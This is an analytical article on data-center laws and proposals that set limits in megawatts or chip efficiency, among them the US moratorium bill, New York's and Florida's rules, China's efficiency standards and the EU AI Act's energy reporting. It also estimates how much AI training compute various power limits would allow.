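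## Laws and rules that set limits in megawatts or work per watt

A data center's electricity use already has legal consequences in several places. Most of the rules protect electricity customers, water supplies or the grid, but one bill in the US Congress, meant to pause AI development, uses megawatts as part of a definition.

### A federal bill to pause AI data centers

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* in the US Senate in March 2026. It would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centers until Congress passes laws that, among other things, require federal approval of AI products before release, give workers a share of the economic gains, and prevent new data centers from raising consumers' electricity bills. The bill's findings quote researchers and company heads warning of mass job losses and human extinction. In *Sanders,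 Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, Sanders's Senate office describes the aim as a pause in AI development "to ensure the safety of humanity".

A site counts as an AI data center if it meets either of two tests:

- Its operator uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill does not define.
- Its maximum rated capacity or total peak load exceeds 20 MW, and it either can deliver 20 kW or more to a single server rack or cools its hardware with liquid.

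The bill has made little progress. LegiScan (2026), a bill-tracking service, lists only its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on March 25. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's version reached the House on June 24 and went to two committees.

In November, Republican Senator Josh Hawley called for a moratorium on data centers and urged his party to act before it lost its Senate majority. Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) lists several senators who might support him, but most of them are concerned mainly with power bills. An earlier bill from Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal would make data centers supply their own power. Their load would then no longer appear on the utility's meter, which is the only instrument outsiders can get readings from without asking the operator. The bill would also require data centers to disclose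 their utility use, but this would only partly make up for the lost meter readings.

### What a rack's power supply reveals

Total power cannot distinguish an AI site from an ordinary data center. With a PUE of 1.3, a 20 MW site has about 15 MW for its computers. That could power roughly 3,100 ordinary server racks at 5 kW each, or 220 racks at 70 kW each, which is what Brookhaven supplies to a rack of five H100 servers.

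Racks of accelerators need so much power because each chip draws hundreds of watts and engineers place the chips close together so they can exchange results quickly. Nvidia rates one DGX H100 server at 10.2 kW, so two in the same rack exceed the bill's 20 kW. Racks of ordinary servers seldom need that much. Liquid cooling is a similar clue, because the densest racks are hard to cool with air.

Neither clue identifies the exact chip or what it is doing. El Capitan, a US supercomputer, draws 29.7 MW and uses liquid cooling, so it would meet the second test even if it ran only physics simulations. A bitcoin mine that draws more than 20 MW and submerges its machines in liquid would also meet it.

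An operator could also avoid the second test by putting one air-cooled B200 server, rated at 14.3 kW, in each rack and limiting each rack's power to match. This would take more floor space and longer cables. The first test would still apply, but an inspector would have to show that the site develops or runs AI models at scale, which requires evidence from inside the site.

Splitting a training run between distant sites might also work. The bill adds together sites under common control if they are "contiguous, adjacent, or otherwise connected". A court would have to decide whether a fibre-optic link between two cities makes them connected.

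### New York and Florida

New York's Executive Order 62, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on July 14, 2026, pauses certain state environmental permits for data centers that consume or can consume 50 MW or more. Projects that need only local permits can still go ahead, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026). The pause lasts until the state's Department of Public Service finishes a study of how data centers affect the environment. Hochul expects the study to take about a year, but the order sets no deadline, according to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026). The department must also hold a conference by December 31, 2026, on connecting large loads to the grid, and publish proposals by February 12, 2027.

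ABC News' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026) reports that Hochul cited utility bills and natural resources as her reasons for the order. When it took effect, data centers had asked to connect more than 12 gigawatts of new load to the state's grid. The order exempts sites used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or research. MeriTalk SLG's *New York Pauses New Hyperscale Data Centers for Up to One Year* reports that the exemption covers Empire AI, a consortium of universities that runs computers for AI research. A rule meant to limit training compute would be less likely to exempt Empire AI.

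The New York legislature had already passed a stricter bill on June 4. It would pause state permits for a year for data centers with a peak demand of 20 MW or more, according to Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026). Governor Hochul's office said in July that the bill needed more work. The bill had still not reached the governor on December 2, according to Inside Climate News' *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough* (2026).

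Florida's law, *An act relating to data centers* (2026), took effect on July 1, according to FSU College of Law's *Florida's New Data Center Framework*. It does not mention artificial intelligence. It requires "large load customers" to pay the full cost of serving them, so that other customers do not bear it. Utilities had until October 1 to file compliant tariffs. Data centers of the same size also face stricter rules on water permits, including a mandatory hearing.

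Florida's threshold is an expected monthly peak of 50 MW, measured as the highest average load over 15 minutes. New York's order is based on what a site can consume, so the two could classify the same site differently. For example, a site with 38,000 H100s and a PUE of 1.3 would peak at about 49 MW at 1 kW per chip, just below Florida's threshold. If New York's regulators used the servers' rated power, the site would be able to consume 63 MW.

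Florida forbids customers from splitting the load at one location into smaller connections to avoid the rule. It adds together the loads of all tenants in a shared building, but not the loads of one customer's sites in different places. This makes sense for a grid, which has to serve everyone at a location. The same method would work badly as a limit on training compute, because ten unrelated tenants using 5 MW each would count as large, while a company training one model across two 45 MW sites would not.

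Thompson and Richesin (2026), in *New data center legislation roundup, April 2026*, list proposals with other thresholds: a pause in Baltimore for sites of 10 MW or more, a Pennsylvania bill with a special electricity rate from 25 MW and an annual fee from 100 MW, and South Carolina bills with tiers that divide at 10 and 50 MW. They also counted nine states where lawmakers had proposed statewide moratoriums. Maine's governor vetoed one because it would have blocked a project in a town that had lost its mill.

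### What 20 MW and 50 MW of H100s could train

The table applies the conversion used for the 100 MW site to three of these limits. The ranges use the same low and high assumptions about PUE, power per chip, utilisation and downtime. The last column assumes GB200 NVL4 servers and training in FP8 at twice the FP16 speed.

| Site power | Number of H100s | Operations in 90 days | Range | Time to reach 10^25 | 90 days on GB200s in FP8 |
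|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 7,700 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 0.7–4.7 × 10^25 | 43 days | 8 × 10^25 |
| 20 MW | 15,400 | 4.1 × 10^25 | 1.4–9.3 × 10^25 | 22 days | 1.6 × 10^26 |
| 50 MW | 38,500 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 0.4–2.3 × 10^26 | 9 days | 4 × 10^26 |

A site just under the 20 MW line could therefore train a model past the EU's threshold in about three weeks. Even in the low case, it would do so within 90 days. At 50 MW, the central estimate happens to match the 10^26-operation threshold in the revoked US order, but New York and Florida did not choose 50 MW for that reason.

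Past training runs show a similar pattern. By Epoch AI's estimates, the GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B runs drew close to 20 MW, one slightly more and the other slightly less, and Pangu Ultra's run passed 10^25 operations on less than a third of that power. Of the four runs, only Grok 3's needed more than 50 MW. The comparison is rough because a site usually has more capacity than any one run uses.

On newer chips in FP8, a 20 MW site could do more computation in 90 days than a 50 MW site full of H100s. The federal bill would slow this growth in computation per megawatt at the sites it covers, because it prohibits upgrades as well as construction. An operator presumably could not replace H100s with GB200s during the moratorium, though switching from FP16 to FP8 needs only new software. New York's order covers construction and expansion, so an operator who replaced the chips without raising the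 site's power might not need a new permit.

### The EU's energy figure and the proxy in reverse

Annex XI of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document the operations used in training, the training time and the model's known or estimated energy consumption. A developer who does not know the energy may base it on information about the computational resources. Bundesnetzagentur's *Energy and resource efficiency*, from Germany's network regulator, describes the same duty. Here the law runs the proxy backwards, from operations to electricity:

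energy = operations ÷ operations per joule achieved × PUE

At 350 billion operations per joule and a PUE of 1.3, a training run of 10^25 operations uses about 10 GWh. With the low and high assumptions from the 100 MW example, the estimate ranges from 4.6 to 27 GWh. A developer who knows its own chips and utilisation can make a much more accurate estimate.

Letting developers calculate energy from the operation count weakens the energy figure as evidence. If the developer measured the energy, a regulator can divide the operations by the joules and compare the result with what the chips can do. Suppose a developer reports 10^25 operations and 2 GWh for a run on H100s in FP16. That is 1.4 trillion operations per joule, but an H100 server at its rated power can do at most 0.78 trillion, so one of the figures must be wrong. If the developer calculated the energy from the operations, the two figures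 will agree even when the operation count is false.

Annex XIII, which lists the criteria for designating models, allows energy use to indicate training compute. If a regulator used an Annex XI energy estimate for this purpose, the reasoning would be circular, because the developer had derived that estimate from the number of operations. Recording whether each energy figure came from a meter would help regulators avoid this problem.

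### Minimum work per watt in China

China's efficiency rules regulate how much work chips do per joule. In March 2025 the Financial Times reported that the National Development and Reform Commission, the country's top economic planner, was advising companies to use chips that met new energy standards in new data centers. According to Investing.com's *Nvidia China sales threatened by new environmental rules* (2025), which summarised the story, Nvidia's H20 did not meet the standards. The H20 was a less powerful chip that the US government allowed Nvidia to sell in China. A chip designed to satisfy an export limit on speed can fail an efficiency standard if its speed is cut proportionally more than its power draw, because it then does less work per joule.

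Quartz relayed reports that the commission had advised Alibaba and Tencent against buying the H20, but that sales were holding up because the standard was not yet strictly enforced. Nvidia was seeking a meeting with the commission's chair and had reportedly adjusted the chip.

By November 2025 Chinese policy favoured chips that were less efficient than the H20. The government had banned certain Nvidia chips in September, and local governments were cutting electricity bills by up to half for large data centers that used domestic chips, according to Semafor's *China slashes big data centers' electric bills* (2025). Wccftech's *China Is Actually Subsidizing Electricity to Cover Up the Power Efficiency* cites a Financial Times figure that Chinese chips were 30–50% less power-efficient than the H20. The same work would take 1.4 to 2 times as much electricity on those chips, so halving the price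 would cancel the extra cost even at 2 times. An efficiency standard that excluded the H20 should have excluded the domestic chips too, if it had applied equally to them.

Other efficiency rules concern buildings. Uptime Institute (2025) reports that German law limits data centers' PUE to 1.5 by 2027 and 1.3 by 2030, with a limit of 1.2 for newer ones. Under China's goals for 2030, data centers should also reach "internationally advanced" levels of work per unit of energy.

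Such rules save electricity if the amount of computing is fixed, but increase computing if the electricity is fixed. A site that lowers its PUE from 1.5 to 1.3 has 15% more power for its computers from the same grid connection. A government that combined a cap in megawatts with a minimum efficiency would therefore raise the number of operations possible under the cap. An international cap in megawatts would favour countries with more efficient chips, since a Chinese site using domestic chips would do 30–50% less work than one of the same power using H20s.

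### Lowering the limit on a schedule

A law could set a limit in megawatts that falls each year. In 90 days, 20 MW of H100s can do 4.1 × 10^25 operations. To keep allowing only that many, a 20 MW limit would have to fall to about 10 MW after two years and 3.7 MW after five if chips do 40% more work per watt each year. If they improve 26% a year, the limit would have to fall to 6.3 MW after five years. To hold capability constant while chips improved 40% a year and training methods improved 2.1-fold a year, the limit would have to fall to 2.3 MW after two years.

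Everyone knows the limits in advance, but legislators have to guess how fast chips will become more efficient. A schedule based on 40% would become too strict if chips improved by only 26%, and too loose if developers gained more by switching to shorter number formats. Limits of a few megawatts would also cover many ordinary data centers, and sites of that size are hard to find from satellite images. Owners who had built within the old limit would want exemptions, and each exemption would allow more computing as their chips improved.

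Regulators could instead review the limit at fixed intervals, as Erben and colleagues propose for the EU's compute threshold. That avoids long forecasts but depends on officials acting promptly. New York's stricter bill has been pending for six months since the legislature passed it. At 40% a year, the computing possible within a fixed limit grows by 18% in that time.

### Tying the limit to measured efficiency

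An indexed limit would replace the forecast with a measurement. A law would fix the number of operations and the length of a run, and regulators would recalculate the power from current efficiency:

power limit = operations × PUE ÷ (operations per joule × seconds)

A power limit equivalent to 10^26 operations in 90 days would be 48 MW, assuming a PUE of 1.3 and 350 billion operations per joule. If the operations per joule double, the equivalent limit falls to 24 MW.

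It is hard to decide whose efficiency to measure. The Green500 would be a poor index, because its leading score has hardly changed since 2024 while AI chips have improved. Data center operators have no better index ready. In *Information Is Power*, written for Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, Maksimov notes that PUE does not measure how well the computers themselves use their power. IT usage effectiveness and IT work capacity would, but they have seen little use and do not yet account for accelerators. Changing utilisation from 20% to 60% would by itself lower the limit in the example from 84 MW to 28 MW.

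An index based on the best chips would be stricter than necessary for sites with old ones. If regulators used each site's own efficiency, operators with wasteful equipment would get a higher limit, which would penalise the improvements that Germany and China want. Regulators would also need to know each site's chips and utilisation, which would let them estimate the operations directly.

### Using power only to trigger an inspection

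Inspectors could also use power to choose which sites to visit, while the legal limit stays in operations. Errors in converting power to operations would then matter less, because a site flagged by mistake would have to answer questions but would not have broken the law. The federal bill contains much of what this approach would need. It would allow the Secretary of Energy to issue subpoenas, demand written answers and conduct inspections. It would also require public quarterly reports on every AI data center, including its energy use, but the reports would not have to include the number of chips or the operations used in training.

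Maksimov proposes more detailed reporting, mainly to help grid planners. The US Energy Information Administration would collect data on each data center's electricity use, broken down by computers, cooling and power delivery, and by training and inference. An operator applying for a grid connection reports its peak demand, which shows how much equipment the utility must build but not how the site uses its power. Maksimov also cites a 2024 finding that Google was the only one of thirteen major AI data center operators to disclose the electricity use of its AI hardware.

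To catch a training run of 10^25 operations on H100s over 90 days, a power trigger for inspections would have to be about 4.8 MW or lower, and about half that for chips two years newer. Triggers that low would also cover many sites that do no AI training. Inspections would require staff, technical skill and access to commercial secrets, and a developer could still avoid them by splitting a run among several sites below the trigger. Inspectors would also have to rely on the operator to report how computing is divided between training and inference, even though the inspection is supposed to check the operator's account.

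### Counting chips

With a limit on the number of chips, an inspector doesn't have to estimate PUE or power per chip. In the 100 MW example, the high estimate was 6.5 times the low one. If the inspector knows how many H100s the site holds, the high estimate is 3.3 times the low one, and the remaining gap comes from utilisation and downtime.

Executive Order 14110 required companies to report clusters with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. A site with about 101,000 H100s would reach that speed in FP16 and draw about 131 MW. With GB200 NVL4 servers, the same speed would take about 68 MW. Unlike the order's threshold, one set in megawatts would have to fall by almost half to keep covering clusters of that speed.

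Counting chips by speed instead of by unit accounts for chips getting faster, but regulators still have to choose a number format for measuring speed. The MIRI draft treaty measures H100-equivalents in FP16, so a developer who trained in FP8 could do up to twice as many operations on the same permitted hardware. A chip would not count for more if its maker improved only its FP8 speed.

The larger objection is that inspectors have to find the chips. Metered electricity and cooling equipment leave traces that an operator cannot easily remove, but chips can move between buildings or change hands in private sales. Koopmanschap and Barten expect on the order of a million to remain unaccounted for even after further tracing. At 35% utilisation, 1% of those, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, could perform 10^25 operations in about 33 days. Inspectors might still find them by monitoring power, since 10,000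 H100s would draw about 13 MW at a PUE of 1.3, but could miss them in a search of sales records.
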